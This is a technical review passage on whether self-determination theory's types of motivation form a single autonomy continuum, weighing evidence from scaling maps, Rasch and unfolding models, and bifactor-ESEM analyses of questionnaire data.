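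Sheldon and colleagues pooled the correlations and mapped the 24 items, which fit better in two dimensions (stress .055) than on a line (.115). These values aren't directly comparable with the .0496 for six types, because more points are harder to fit. In two dimensions, the items form a semicircle, with intrinsic motivation at one end, amotivation at the other, and introjection at the top of the curve.

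The horizontal axis runs from the autonomous items to the controlled and amotivated ones, but neighbouring types overlap at both ends. "Meaningful", an identified item, is closer to the autonomous end (−1.26) than the intrinsic items "interesting" (−1.19) and "fun" (−1.11). At the opposite end, "I don't have any choice", an external item, is at .98, beyond two of the four amotivation items. The vertical axis separates these types, with all the intrinsic items below all the identified ones and all the amotivation items below all the external ones.

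Mapping the six subscales instead of the items gives an almost perfect fit even on a line, with stress below .001, but the line puts intrinsic motivation and identified regulation at exactly the same point. Non-metric scaling allows this because it only has to get the ranking of the distances right. The two subscales correlate so strongly that they should be very close, and a distance of zero satisfies the ranking as well as any other small distance. The fit is this close partly because there are so few constraints on six points on a line.

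### Angles in place of positions

A circumplex is an arrangement of variables around a circle. In its simplest form, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between them, so it falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°, then rises again. Sheldon and colleagues used a more flexible version from Browne (1992), which also allows some variables to fit the circle more closely than others. They measured the angles from intrinsic motivation.

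If we treat intrinsic motivation as the direction of full autonomy, the cosine of each type's angle measures how far it points toward autonomy, and the sine measures how far it points in a direction unrelated to autonomy.

| Type | Angle | Confidence interval | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0° | fixed | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Identified | 11° | 5° to 16° | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Positive introjection | 63° | 54° to 71° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
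| Negative introjection | 103° | 96° to 111° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| External | 133° | 125° to 142° | −0.68 | 0.73 |
| Amotivation | 184° | 174° to 195° | −1.00 | −0.07 |

A line can't separate intrinsic from identified because cosines barely change near 0°. Going from 0° to 11° changes the cosine by only .02, while going from 90° to 101° changes it by .19. The angles do separate all the types, since none of their confidence intervals overlap.

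Both kinds of introjection lie mostly off the autonomy dimension. Acting out of pride leans somewhat toward autonomy and acting out of shame slightly away from it, but what they share is largely unrelated to autonomy.

A circle has no natural starting point, so the choice to measure from intrinsic motivation comes from the theory. If the axis pointed at identified regulation instead, identified would score 1.00 and intrinsic .98, so the map doesn't show which of the two is more autonomous.

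An arc is compatible with a simplex. Sheldon and colleagues cite Browne's proof that neighbouring, positively correlated variables on a circle form a simplex, and they extend the idea to types that correlate negatively. Over a half-circle, the correlation falls steadily from 1 to −1, so the types still have a definite order with two ends. A full circle would have no ends, and amotivation would be next to intrinsic motivation, but the two are 184° apart, which is about as far as they can be.

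The model fits the six subscales acceptably, with a root mean square error of approximation (a measure of misfit, ideally below .08) of .079. Spacing the types evenly over 180° nearly doubles the error, to .152. In the meta-analysis, the types also had a consistent order and uneven gaps.

Sheldon and colleagues also fitted a model like Li and Harmer's, in which arrows connect each type of motivation to the next in a chain. In all four samples, it fit worse than a model that let the types correlate freely. Among students explaining their choice of major, adding a direct negative link between amotivation and intrinsic motivation made the chain fit as well as the freely correlated model. That link is consistent with an arc, whose ends point in opposite directions.

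The samples differ a lot, though, which the pooled angles don't show. Among 311 Missouri students who explained why they went to class, intrinsic motivation correlated .30 with identified regulation, .15 and .11 with positive and negative introjection, .21 with external regulation, and .16 with amotivation. The correlations fall and then rise slightly, and students who enjoyed class were a little more likely than others to say they no longer knew why they went. Some students may agree with any questionnaire item, which would raise all these correlations. Whatever the cause, a half-circle in the pooled data doesn't guarantee one in each sample.

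Sheldon and colleagues published the finished questionnaire, with further questions about taking responsibility, in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum* (2017). They again concluded that scaling and circumplex analyses supported the continuum. In *Assessing self-determined motivation for drinking alcohol via the Comprehensive Relative Autonomy Index* (2025), Courtney, Russell and Conroy adapted the 24 items to drinking. Among 274 adults who drank at least weekly, the items and subscales followed the expected order on the map. But factor analysis supported only five types, without negative introjection, so the correct order didn't guarantee that all six types were distinct.

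### What the height means

One possible explanation for the extra dimension, raised by Howard and colleagues, is noise. That may be right for their six points, where adding the dimension lowers Stress-I only from .0496 to .035. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the semicircle, because random error would scatter the items of each type up and down the map. Instead, all four amotivation items are near the bottom and all eight introjected items are in the upper half.

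According to Howard and colleagues, Sheldon's team later made the more interesting proposal that height reflects how much effort or self-control each kind of motivation requires. Someone who enjoys an activity doesn't have to force herself, and someone with no intention of doing it doesn't try. This fits the semicircle, where both ends are low. But external regulation is highest on Howard and colleagues' flat map, while in the 2015 data it is well below both kinds of introjection. Neither dataset includes a measure of effort, so the proposal is based on how the maps look.

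Roth and colleagues suggested that the difference between approaching something good and avoiding something bad might form a dimension of its own, or instead make avoidance less autonomous than approach within each type of motivation. Sheldon's data favour the second possibility for introjection. On the map of subscales, pride (approach) and shame (avoidance) have almost the same height (.54 and .55), but pride is much nearer the autonomous end. The difference between approach and avoidance therefore doesn't explain the height of the arc.

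The 2015 working paper describes the dimension as an item's distance from the centre of the continuum. This is accurate but doesn't explain much, because it is another way of describing a bent line. If types near the middle are high and types near the ends are low, a type's height follows from its position along the arc and adds no further information about it.

In multidimensional scaling, a line often appears as a curve, which psychologists call the Guttman effect and statisticians call a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) examines votes in the US House of Representatives, where politicians lie along a left-right spectrum but can appear on the map as a curve. The article shows that such curves arise when the data are only local, meaning that they distinguish near neighbours from more distant members but not far from very far. The ends of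 the line then look closer together than they really are, and the map bends to bring them in. Something similar may be happening in the data from the Missouri students who explained why they went to class, where correlations with intrinsic motivation stopped falling after introjection.

An arc of this kind would be harmless to the theory, but the map would look the same if some real quality peaked in the middle. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure independent of the map. Ryan and Connell's measure of worry about failure is independent, and it peaks at introjection, as height on the map does. This doesn't prove that worry, or the self-pressure behind it, causes the arc, but it makes dismissing the arc as an artefact risky.

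The evidence changes when researchers include motives that the theory doesn't list. Di Domenico, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Student Motivation Using a Bass Ackward Strategy*, gave 2,050 American undergraduates items drawn from 83 questionnaires and reduced the items to 26 motives. They first subtracted each student's average score, which removes any general tendency to agree. Stress, a measure of how poorly the map fits the data, fell from .148 with one dimension to .038 with two, and a third dimension helped much less.

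The horizontal axis ran from enjoyment to boredom and resembled the autonomy continuum. Di Domenico and colleagues found the vertical axis harder to interpret, but speculated that it contrasts concern for others' opinions with concern for oneself.

This dimension can't be only a bend in one line. On a single line, straight or curved, motives equally far from the enjoyment end would be next to each other. Self-forgiveness and indifference to others' evaluations were about as far from enjoyment as shame and the wish to look smart, but the two groups were far apart vertically.

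## Rasch and unfolding models: how people at different points answer items

Correlation tables and maps arrange the types of motivation, but they don't place people on the line. Item response models give each person and each questionnaire item a position on the same scale and predict the person's answer from the two positions. If reasons for acting form a line and each person has a place on it, one number for the chemistry student should predict her answer to every item. How well this works depends heavily on what the model assumes about agreement.

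### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. In its simplest form, it covers questions that people either pass or fail. Let θ be a person's ability and b an item's difficulty. The probability that she passes is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals a test item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, she has a 73% chance, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. Leeming and Harris (2022) explain in *Measuring Foreign Language Students' Self-Determination* that the "difficulty" of a questionnaire item is how easily people can endorse it.

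Rasch's model suits arithmetic because someone who can divide fractions can almost certainly add whole numbers. In a perfectly regular test, whoever passes a hard item passes all the easier ones. Rasch's model is a version of this rule that allows for slips and lucky guesses. If two people answer the same items, their estimated abilities under the model depend only on their total scores, not on which items they passed.

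For rating scales, researchers can use the partial credit model, which treats each step up the scale as a small Rasch item. If P(k) is the probability of choosing rating k, then

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − b(k)

A seven-point item has six such steps, each with its own difficulty, and the item's overall difficulty is the average of the six. "Agree" can therefore mark a higher level on one item than on another. Using a closely related model, Leeming and Harris found that "agree" on one item about autonomy marked the same level as "slightly agree" on another.

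In a Rasch model, someone who agrees with a hard item should also agree with all the easier ones. This is doubtful when the items are reasons for doing something. Suppose the scale measures autonomy and the items run from external (easy) to intrinsic (hard). A student who revises because chemistry is fun should then also agree that she revises because she would be ashamed not to and because she would get into trouble otherwise, but SDT predicts that she will tend to disagree with those reasons.

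Reverse-scoring the external items, so that rejecting them counts towards autonomy, works for the ends of the continuum but not for the middle. A student who moves from acting out of obedience to acting out of guilt has become more autonomous, and so has one who moves from guilt to conviction. Agreement with an item about guilt should therefore rise and then fall as autonomy increases, and neither direction of scoring is right for such an item.

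### The work and academic scales

Chemolli and Gagné applied the partial credit model to workers' answers on the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale and students' answers on the Academic Motivation Scale. For their main test, they examined the residuals, the differences between people's actual ratings and those the model predicted. If one dimension explains the answers, the residuals should be noise. If people who rate one item higher than predicted also tend to rate certain other items higher than predicted, those items share something besides that dimension.

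Researchers can look for such patterns with a principal component analysis of the residuals. Its eigenvalues measure the strength of each pattern in units of one item's worth of variation. Leeming and Harris cite a strict benchmark, under which a largest eigenvalue above 1.4 may indicate a further dimension, and a looser one, under which values up to 2 are acceptable. Neither of Chemolli and Gagné's questionnaires was unidimensional. Howard and colleagues summarize this result as no support for a continuum of self-determination.

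Individually, however, the items fitted well. Chemolli and Gagné used two fit statistics, infit and outfit, which average the squared residuals in different ways. Both should be close to 1, and values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable. All 16 work items and 22 of the 24 academic items were within that range. The other two, both introjected items, had outfit values of 1.52 and 1.62. These statistics measure the size of each item's residuals but can miss correlations between the residuals of different items, so items can fit well individually even when the residual test fails.

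The model fitted people less well. Among the workers, 22% had infit values above 1.5, meaning their answers were more erratic than the model predicts, and another 30% had values below 0.5, meaning their answers were more regular than it predicts. Among the students, about 15% were too erratic and 16% too regular. Chemolli and Gagné note that the model's estimates are a poor guide to these people's true positions on the dimension.

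Some misfit is inevitable when each person answers only 16 items. If the residuals were independent and normally distributed, roughly 9% of workers would be above 1.5 and 5% below 0.5, but the observed figures are much higher. Because the items differ little in difficulty, the workers whose answers were too regular probably include many who gave nearly the same rating to every item.

### Amount of motivation

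Chemolli and Gagné also published each item's difficulty and its correlation with the single dimension. Averaged by type, these are:

| Type | Work: difficulty | Work: correlation | Academic: difficulty | Academic: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.31 | .49 | −0.09 | .47 |
| Introjected | −0.16 | .56 | 0.54 | .44 |
| Identified | −0.18 | .59 | −0.59 | .28 |
| Intrinsic | −0.23 | .55 | 0.05 | .50 |

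All 40 items correlate positively with the dimension, from .20 to .65. If the dimension were autonomy, people high on it should reject external items such as "Because I risk losing my job if I don't put enough effort in it" (from the work scale, reproduced in *Driven to stay or leave*, an article on pharmacists' motivation). Instead, they tend to agree with external items almost as much as with intrinsic ones. The dimension looks like the amount of motivation a person reports, or simply their readiness to agree with questionnaire items.

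The scoring made this result very likely. Chemolli and Gagné seem to have counted agreement with any item as a higher score, because reversed external items would be unlikely to correlate so well with the rest. In a Rasch model, a person's position then depends only on the sum of her ratings, and a sum tends to correlate with its parts even when some of them are opposed. An equally weighted sum of the four pooled subscales from the 2017 meta-analysis correlates .55 with external regulation and .70 with intrinsic motivation, although those two subscales correlate −.09 with each other.

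Chemolli and Gagné's test therefore shows that the reasons don't all measure one quantity that rises with agreement with any of them. The idea that they do was never part of SDT. Chemolli and Gagné quote a definition by which several psychological processes can form one dimension "as long as they function in unison", but in SDT external regulation and intrinsic motivation are not supposed to do so.

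The difficulties don't support a cumulative scale of autonomy either. On such a scale, intrinsic items should be hardest, because agreeing with them would take the most autonomy. But on the work scale, external items are hardest on average and intrinsic items are easiest. The averages for the last three types are within 0.07 of each other, and the easiest single item is an introjected one (−0.51). If Chemolli and Gagné numbered the items as *Driven to stay or leave* does, that item is "Because it makes me feel proud of myself."

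On the academic scale, introjected items are the hardest to endorse and identified items the easiest, with external and intrinsic items close together between them. This order doesn't match the continuum in either direction. But difficulty here mostly reflects how popular a reason is, and SDT doesn't predict which reasons will be popular. The types can be in the right order by autonomy even if students find the importance of a degree easier to endorse than any other reason. The difficulties count against the continuum only if agreement is cumulative.

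### Local independence and the second component

Sheldon and colleagues replied that the Rasch model was the wrong test. It assumes local independence, which means that among people at the same position on the dimension, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. For two items,

P(agree with both, given θ) = P₁(θ) × P₂(θ)

Any questionnaire with subscales breaks this rule, because test-makers write several items for each type of motivation so that the answers will go together. If the chemistry student says she would feel ashamed not to revise, she will probably also say she would feel bad about herself, whatever her overall position. Sheldon and colleagues add that the Rasch model assumes all items separate people equally sharply, whereas factor analyses usually find items of unequal strength.

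This is a good objection to treating the residual test as a test of order, because distinct types would fail the test even if they were perfectly ordered. Leeming and Harris avoided the problem by applying the model to each construct separately. They gave 600 Japanese economics students questionnaires on psychological needs and on reasons for learning English. The constructs were largely unidimensional, though some items worked badly. A Rasch model can evidently suit one type of motivation at a time even if it doesn't suit all of them together.

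But anyone who makes this objection must accept that researchers can't treat all the items as measures of one quantity. Sheldon and colleagues instead look for the continuum among the subscales, where they expect autonomy to be the strongest ordering principle, even if other dimensions exist.

They also point out that a simplex can produce two strong components in a principal component analysis, so the two that Chemolli and Gagné found may be evidence for the continuum. The pooled correlations from the meta-analysis show how this could happen. For the four types on Chemolli and Gagné's item lists, they give these two components:

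| Component | Share of variation | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% | .42 | .80 | .94 | .78 |
| Second | 32.5% | .84 | .44 | −.27 | −.57 |

The first component is positive for every type, so it resembles amount of motivation. The second orders the types exactly as the continuum does. A Rasch analysis that scores all items in the same direction removes something close to the first component, which leaves the order of the types in the residuals and causes the scale to fail the residual test.

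Chemolli and Gagné's own data may differ from the pooled data. The number of components is also weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated clusters of reasons would also produce two strong components. The evidence for order is in the loadings. The table only partly supports Sheldon and colleagues, because autonomy is only the second strongest dimension in it. When amotivation and integrated regulation are included, the first component looks more like the continuum, with loadings of −.39 for amotivation, .16 for external, .63 for introjected, and about .9 or more for the other three. Whether a questionnaire seems to measure mainly amount of motivation or mainly autonomy depends partly on which types it includes.

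A later Rasch study, *Academic Motivation Scale's psychometric attribute* by Julianto, Sumintono and colleagues, analysed the answers of 1,193 Indonesian vocational students to all 28 items of the Academic Motivation Scale. They reversed the amotivation scores, so that rejecting amotivation counted as motivation. The largest residual eigenvalue was still about 6, twice the limit they used, and they traced it to the amotivation items. They suggest that negatively worded statements confused the students. Rejecting "I don't know why I'm at school" may also be different from having many reasons to be there.

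Julianto and colleagues had already removed 178 of their original 1,381 respondents (13%) because their answers fitted the model badly. This makes the remaining data look more orderly than students' answers are. A similar share of the workers Chemolli and Gagné studied (12.6%) had outfit values in the worst category, but these workers stayed in the analysis.

### Agreement that rises and falls

In an unfolding model, people agree most with the items nearest their own position and less with items on either side, so agreement with an item doesn't keep rising along the continuum. For example, a political moderate may reject one statement as too left-wing and another as too right-wing. Similarly, two students may both answer "disagree" to an item about guilt, one because she feels no inner pressure and merely obeys, the other because she has moved past guilt to conviction.

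The generalized graded unfolding model, which researchers have used for motivation, separates these cases by assuming two hidden answers behind each visible "agree" or "disagree", one from below the item and one from above it. Let δ be the item's position and d = θ − δ the person's distance from it. Let α measure how sharply agreement changes, and let w be roughly the distance at which it falls to a half. The four hidden answers have these weights:

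- disagree from below: 1
- agree from below: e^(α(d + w))
- agree from above: e^(α(2d + w))
- disagree from above: e^(3αd)

The probability of agreeing is the sum of the two middle weights divided by the sum of all four. Versions for rating scales divide the answers into more categories.

Suppose the four types are one unit apart, from external at 1 to intrinsic at 4, and the chemistry student is at 3, the position of identified regulation. With α = 4 and w = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the two kinds of model give her these probabilities of agreeing:

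| Item | Position | Rasch | Unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" | 1 | .88 | .00 |
| "Because I will feel bad about myself if I don't do it" | 2 | .73 | .12 |
| "Because I want to understand the subject" | 3 | .50 | .88 |
| "Because it's fun" | 4 | .27 | .12 |

Under the Rasch model, the student who studies out of conviction is most likely to agree with the item about getting into trouble. Under the unfolding model, she agrees with the identified item and rejects the others. She rejects the guilt item because she is above it on the continuum, and the fun item because she is below it. The unfolding pattern is much closer to what it would mean for a person to be at a point on the autonomy continuum.

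The choice of model also affects how many dimensions researchers find. *Analyzing the Dimensionality of Academic Motivation Scale* (Kula Kartal and Kutlu, 2020) cites work by Tay and Drasgow showing that wrongly assuming agreement rises steadily along a dimension can lead to wrong conclusions about a questionnaire's structure. Answers that unfold along one dimension can appear two-dimensional when analyzed with a cumulative model. Chemolli and Gagné's result therefore leaves open whether an unfolding model with a single dimension would fit.

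### Tests of unfolding

*Modeling self-determination theory motivation data by using unfolding IRT* (*European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, 2021) tested this with two independent samples of students, who answered questions about their motivation for mathematics and for German as a native language. (IRT, or item response theory, is the family of models that includes Rasch's.) The unfolding model fitted better than a cumulative one, and the estimated item positions clustered almost perfectly by type of regulation.

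This is the best evidence from item response models for a continuum, since a single dimension was enough to separate the types. But a model can fit better than a poor alternative and still fit badly. The separation between items also doesn't show that a typical student has one position on the continuum and answers accordingly.

That gap looks large in Kula Kartal and Kutlu's results. They gave the Academic Motivation Scale to 1,858 students at Ankara University and compared an unfolding model with the graded response model, a cumulative model that allows some items to separate people more sharply than others. The unfolding model produced estimates only after they dropped two of the 28 items. The unfolding model scored about 128,200 on the Akaike information criterion, and the cumulative model about 151,400. Lower scores on this criterion are better, and they reflect accurate prediction with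 a penalty for extra parameters. By one measure, 24 of the 26 remaining items fitted the unfolding model.

For individual students, however, the cumulative model fitted better. By an index of how plausible each student's answers were under the model, 84% of students fitted the cumulative model and only 17% the unfolding model. This may be because the unfolding model makes sharper predictions, which are better on average but too confident for most individuals. Whatever the cause, a model that fits so few students is a weak basis for placing them on a line.

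The reported size of the unfolding model's advantage may also be unreliable. Kula Kartal and Kutlu estimated the two models with different programs, which may not calculate fit in the same way. They also report an average misfit of about 1,800 for single items under the cumulative (graded response) model, where the usual limit is 3. That model has enough free parameters to reproduce how often students choose each rating on an item, so a figure this large looks more like a computing problem than a failure of the model. Overall, they preferred a third model, with one general and several specific factors.

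Miller's 2007 dissertation, an earlier unfolding analysis, initially gave less favourable results. Kula Kartal and Kutlu report that only 18 of the Academic Motivation Scale's 28 items fitted the model.

### People with several reasons

People often have several reasons at once, which is the main difficulty for unfolding. Howard and colleagues cite studies that sorted people by their whole pattern of scores and found that individuals endorse multiple types of motivation at the same time. Ryan and Connell's schoolchildren also gave fairly high average ratings to both identified and external reasons.

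An unfolding model can partly explain why a student agrees with several types of regulation. If agreement falls slowly with distance from her position, a student between introjected and identified regulation will agree with both, and if it falls slowly enough, she can agree with three or four types. But the more slowly it falls, the less we can infer about her reasons from her position. Agreement can also still have only one peak, so if she agrees with an external item and an intrinsic one, she should agree with the items between them at least as strongly as with the one of those two she agrees with less.

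Many ordinary people break that rule. The chemistry student may enjoy the subject and also want to keep her phone, yet feel no shame when she skips an evening's revision. She would then agree with items at both ends of the extrinsic-to-intrinsic range and reject some in the middle. Chemolli and Gagné object to single motivation scores on similar grounds, because such a score places a person at one point on the continuum although she has scores at several.

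A one-dimensional unfolding model also can't separate how strongly a student holds her reasons from the mixture of reasons she has. Two students may have the same mixture of reasons to study, but one holds them strongly and the other weakly. The model can fit the second student's lukewarm answers only by moving her away from the items, towards or past one end of the line, which makes her seem more controlled or more autonomous than the first. The Rasch analyses captured how strongly students held their reasons overall, but not what kinds of reasons they had.

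Kula Kartal and Kutlu suggest trying a multidimensional unfolding model. In principle, it could give each student both a position and a level, though it would no longer describe her motivation with one number.

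## Bifactor models: one general factor beside several specific ones

A bifactor model uses one set of answers to score each person on a general factor that all the items share and on a specific factor for each type of motivation. In the Rasch analyses, distinct types of motivation counted against the continuum, whatever their order. A bifactor model lets researchers assume that the types are distinct and then check whether what they have in common follows the continuum.

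### How the models describe an answer

Confirmatory factor analysis is the usual starting point. The researcher decides in advance which items measure which type of motivation, and each item reflects only that type. If the answers are standardized, a person's answer to an item is

x = λF + ε

Here F is her score on the latent factor for that type, λ is the item's loading, and ε is everything else, including error. The factors can correlate, and a student's answer about shame is related to her answer about enjoyment only because introjection and intrinsic motivation are correlated.

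Real items are less pure than this. Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2018), in *Using Bifactor Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling to Test for a Continuum Structure*, analysed 1,124 Canadian employees' answers to the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale. "Because it makes me feel proud of myself" is an introjected item, but it also had a loading of .31 on the identified factor. Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) allows for this by letting every item load on every factor. With six types of motivation, the equation becomes

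x = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + λ₆F₆ + ε

In ESEM, the researcher still specifies which loadings should be large, and the program keeps the others (the cross-loadings) as close to zero as it can. If a model wrongly fixes the cross-loadings at zero, the overlap between items inflates the correlations between factors, and tests of the simplex pattern rely on those correlations. Litalien, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination*, gave the Academic Motivation Scale to 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students in Canada. Among the undergraduates, identified regulation correlated .54 with the pleasure of learning (one of the scale's three kinds of intrinsic motivation) in the confirmatory model, but only .28 in ESEM.

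In its basic form, a bifactor model describes each answer with two factors:

x = λ_G G + λ_S S + ε

G is the general factor and S is the specific factor for the item's type. All the factors in the model are uncorrelated, so a squared loading is the share of an item's variance that the factor explains. If an item about shame has a general loading of .5 and a specific loading of .6, the general factor explains 25% of the variance in answers and the specific factor explains 36%, leaving 39% unexplained. The chemistry student's specific score measures how far her answers about shame and pride depart from what her general score predicts.

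In this basic form, items of different types can correlate only through the general factor, so their expected correlation is the product of their loadings on that factor. The pooled correlations from the 2017 meta-analysis did not follow this rule. Most researchers therefore add ESEM's cross-loadings and call the result bifactor-ESEM.

If the types form a continuum, their loadings on the general factor should rise in order, from negative or near zero for amotivation and external regulation to strongly positive for intrinsic motivation. If every type had about the same loading, the general factor would look more like the amount of motivation, or a tendency to agree with items.

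### The order of the loadings

These are the ranges of general loadings that Howard and colleagues found among employees and that Litalien and colleagues found among students, using bifactor-ESEM:

| Type | Employees | Undergraduates | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .71 to .75 | .47 to .83 | .48 to .79 |
| Identified | .56 to .79 | .37 to .49 | .28 to .42 |
| Introjected | .26 to .61 | .38 to .60 | .28 to .55 |
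| External | −.07 to .25 | .13 to .33 | .05 to .28 |
| Amotivation | −.35 to −.30 | −.40 to −.31 | −.22 to −.09 |

The employees' loadings mostly follow the continuum, although identified and intrinsic items overlap. The students' loadings are in order at the ends but not in the middle, where introjected items load at least as strongly as identified ones. This exception is significant because the theory classifies introjected motivation as controlled and identified motivation as autonomous.

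Litalien and colleagues suggest that wording may be part of the problem. The scale's introjected items are about succeeding and proving oneself, and one of its three kinds of intrinsic motivation is the pleasure of accomplishing things. Among the undergraduates, two of the four accomplishment items loaded almost entirely on the general factor (.74 and .83), so that factor may be weighted towards accomplishment, and the introjected items may load on it for that reason.

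But this can't be the whole explanation. Bureau and Guay (2023) fitted the same kind of model, without the accomplishment items, to five samples of students in Quebec. On average, the loadings were in order: .62 for intrinsic, .56 for identified, .47 for introjected, .27 for external and −.36 for amotivation. In one sample of 710 college students, however, introjected items had the highest average loading (.55, against .53 for intrinsic and .49 for identified). Across the five samples, the average for introjected items ranged from .14 to .61. Students in all five samples answered the same questionnaire in French, so its wording can't easily account for this range.

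### What the specific factors still explain

If the general factor captured everything important about motivation, the specific factors would add little to predictions of how people feel and what they intend to do. Both research teams compared predictions from the general factor alone with predictions from all the factors. The table shows the share of variation each explained.

| Outcome | General factor alone | All factors |
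|---|---|---|
| Employees' emotional attachment to their employer | 38% | 42% |
| Employees' sense that leaving would cost them too much | 0% | 14% |
| Employees' satisfaction of the need for autonomy | 15% | 26% |
| Undergraduates' vitality | 5% | 13% |
| Undergraduates' anxiety and physical symptoms | 2% | 21% |
| Graduate students' grades | 1% | 10% |
| Graduate students' intention to drop out | 10% | 50% |
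| Graduate students' satisfaction with their studies | 17% | 37% |

Extra predictors nearly always explain a little more variance, but most of these increases are too large to dismiss for that reason. The largest increase, for the intention to drop out, is less impressive than it looks. The specific amotivation factor had a coefficient of .63 and, because the factors are uncorrelated, squaring that coefficient shows that the factor accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points. An amotivation item like "I can't see why I go to university" is already close to a statement that one might leave.

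The employee data contain better evidence that the types differ in kind. The work questionnaire divides external regulation into social reasons, such as winning approval, and material ones, such as pay and job security. After Howard and colleagues accounted for the general factor, employees with stronger social reasons were more attached to their employer, while those with stronger material reasons were less attached. Both kinds of reason belong at the same place on the continuum, so their degree of autonomy doesn't explain the difference.

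Specific factors are easy to misread. Litalien and colleagues caution that a specific introjection score doesn't measure introjection as the theory defines it, because the model has removed the self-determination that introjection shares with the other types. Readers also need to look at the general factor to interpret the score.

### Relative autonomy or amount of self-determination

SDT researchers often describe the continuum as one of relative autonomy, the balance between reasons that are a person's own and reasons that control her. If the general factor measured that balance, people with higher scores should report less shame and outside pressure, so introjected and external items should have negative loadings. But among the employees, introjected items had positive loadings and external items had loadings near zero. Howard and colleagues concluded that the factor measures the quantity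 of self-determined motivation. On this reading, a person with a high score has many reasons of her own, whatever pressures she also feels.

Stenling, Martin and Hargreaves (2023), in *Factor Structure, Criterion-Related Validity, and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance*, reached the same conclusion about eating. They asked 1,447 women in New Zealand, aged 40 to 51, why they ate the way they did. Average loadings on the general factor were .82 for intrinsic items, .77 for integrated, .67 for identified, .19 for introjected, .04 for external and −.21 for amotivation.

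Unlike the model used with employees, theirs was a "bifactor S−1" model, which has no specific factor for intrinsic motivation. Bureau and Guay proposed this version for SDT because the theory treats intrinsic motivation as the prototype of self-determination, so it seemed odd to make intrinsic motivation and self-determination uncorrelated. But without a specific factor of its own, intrinsic motivation largely defines the general factor, and another item's general loading is roughly its correlation with intrinsic motivation. The orderly loadings therefore closely resemble one row of a simplex table. The .04 for external items means that women who enjoyed eating the way they did reported about as much outside pressure as other women.

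Bureau and Guay interpret the specific factors in this model as the parts of each extrinsic type that are not self-determined. That is hard to reconcile with the eating data. Higher scores on the specific factor for integrated regulation went with a lower body mass index about as strongly as higher general scores did (coefficients of −.28 and −.27). Higher specific scores also went with eating more fruit and vegetables and with less binge eating. A simpler explanation is that the general factor is mostly enjoyment, and that integrated regulation adds a different motive that is also self-determined.

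Bureau and Guay also found that the general factor in their version predicted grades better than the one in the usual model, with an average coefficient of .21 instead of .14. But in the usual model, the specific factor for intrinsic motivation also predicted grades, with a coefficient of .16. Since .14² + .16² is about .21², the new general factor seems to have combined two predictors that the usual model keeps separate. The two models as a whole explained almost the same share of the variation in grades, 10.8% and 11.2%.

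Response style also makes it harder to tell whether the general factor measures relative autonomy or amount of motivation. Bureau and Guay note that the factor can absorb a tendency to agree with everything. Suppose an intrinsic item has a true general loading of .7 and an external item has one of −.1. They should correlate −.07. If readiness to agree accounts for 9% of the variation in each answer, it adds .09, and the observed correlation becomes .02. A small negative loading could easily disappear this way. The negative loadings for amotivation show that the general factor isn't only a readiness to agree, but the near-zero loadings for external items are not strong evidence that pressure and autonomy are unrelated.

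The general factor also depends on which types of motivation a questionnaire covers. Guay and Bureau (2018), in *Motivation at school*, left out amotivation. According to Bureau and Guay's later article, the remaining types had similar loadings, so the factor seemed to measure how much motivation students had, not how self-determined it was. Gunnell and Gaudreau's earlier exercise study of 186 university students also found a general factor whose loadings didn't follow the continuum. The first component of the pooled correlations also looked like amount of motivation when amotivation was left out, and more like the continuum when it was included.

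In their 2020 review, Howard and colleagues argue that the continuum has a negative end, amotivation, rather than starting at zero with external regulation. They describe amotivation's loadings as "high and negative". Among employees, they found loadings between −.35 and −.30, which are clearly negative but much weaker than the positive loadings at the other end.

### Good fit from flexible models

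Bifactor-ESEM has become popular well beyond motivation research. Gegenfurtner, in *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, reviewed its fit in 158 studies with 778,624 participants. The obvious concern is that a model with so many adjustable numbers will fit almost anything. Litalien and colleagues compared four models of the same answers:

| Model | Parameters | CFI, undergraduates | BIC, undergraduates | CFI, graduates | BIC, graduates |
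|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 77 | .931 | 48,569 | .925 | 49,599 |
| Bifactor without cross-loadings | 84 | .890 | 48,916 | .889 | 49,915 |
| ESEM | 203 | .974 | 48,818 | .969 | 49,854 |
| Bifactor-ESEM | 224 | .985 | 48,854 | .975 | 49,903 |

The parameters are the numbers in each model that are adjusted to reproduce the 406 variances and covariances of the 28 items. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well the model reproduces them, and values above .95 count as excellent. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures fit too, but adds a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better.

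Bifactor-ESEM has the best CFI among both undergraduates and graduate students, but the BIC favours the plain confirmatory model by 285 and 304 points respectively. A difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, favours bifactor-ESEM in both groups. In the employee data, bifactor-ESEM improved on ESEM's CFI by less than .01, although it was the only model that passed a test of exact fit.

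Even if a bifactor-ESEM fits clearly better than an ESEM, that doesn't show that a general factor exists. Rotating the factors in an exploratory model changes what they mean but not how well the model fits. Litalien and colleagues' bifactor-ESEM, with one general and seven specific factors, therefore fits exactly as well as an ordinary ESEM with eight correlated factors. Its advantage over their seven-factor ESEM shows only that adding an eighth factor improves fit.

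In the eating study, Stenling and colleagues fitted one model with six correlated types and no general factor, and another with a general factor and five specific ones. Both had a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 632.129 with 147 degrees of freedom, so we can't choose between them based on fit.

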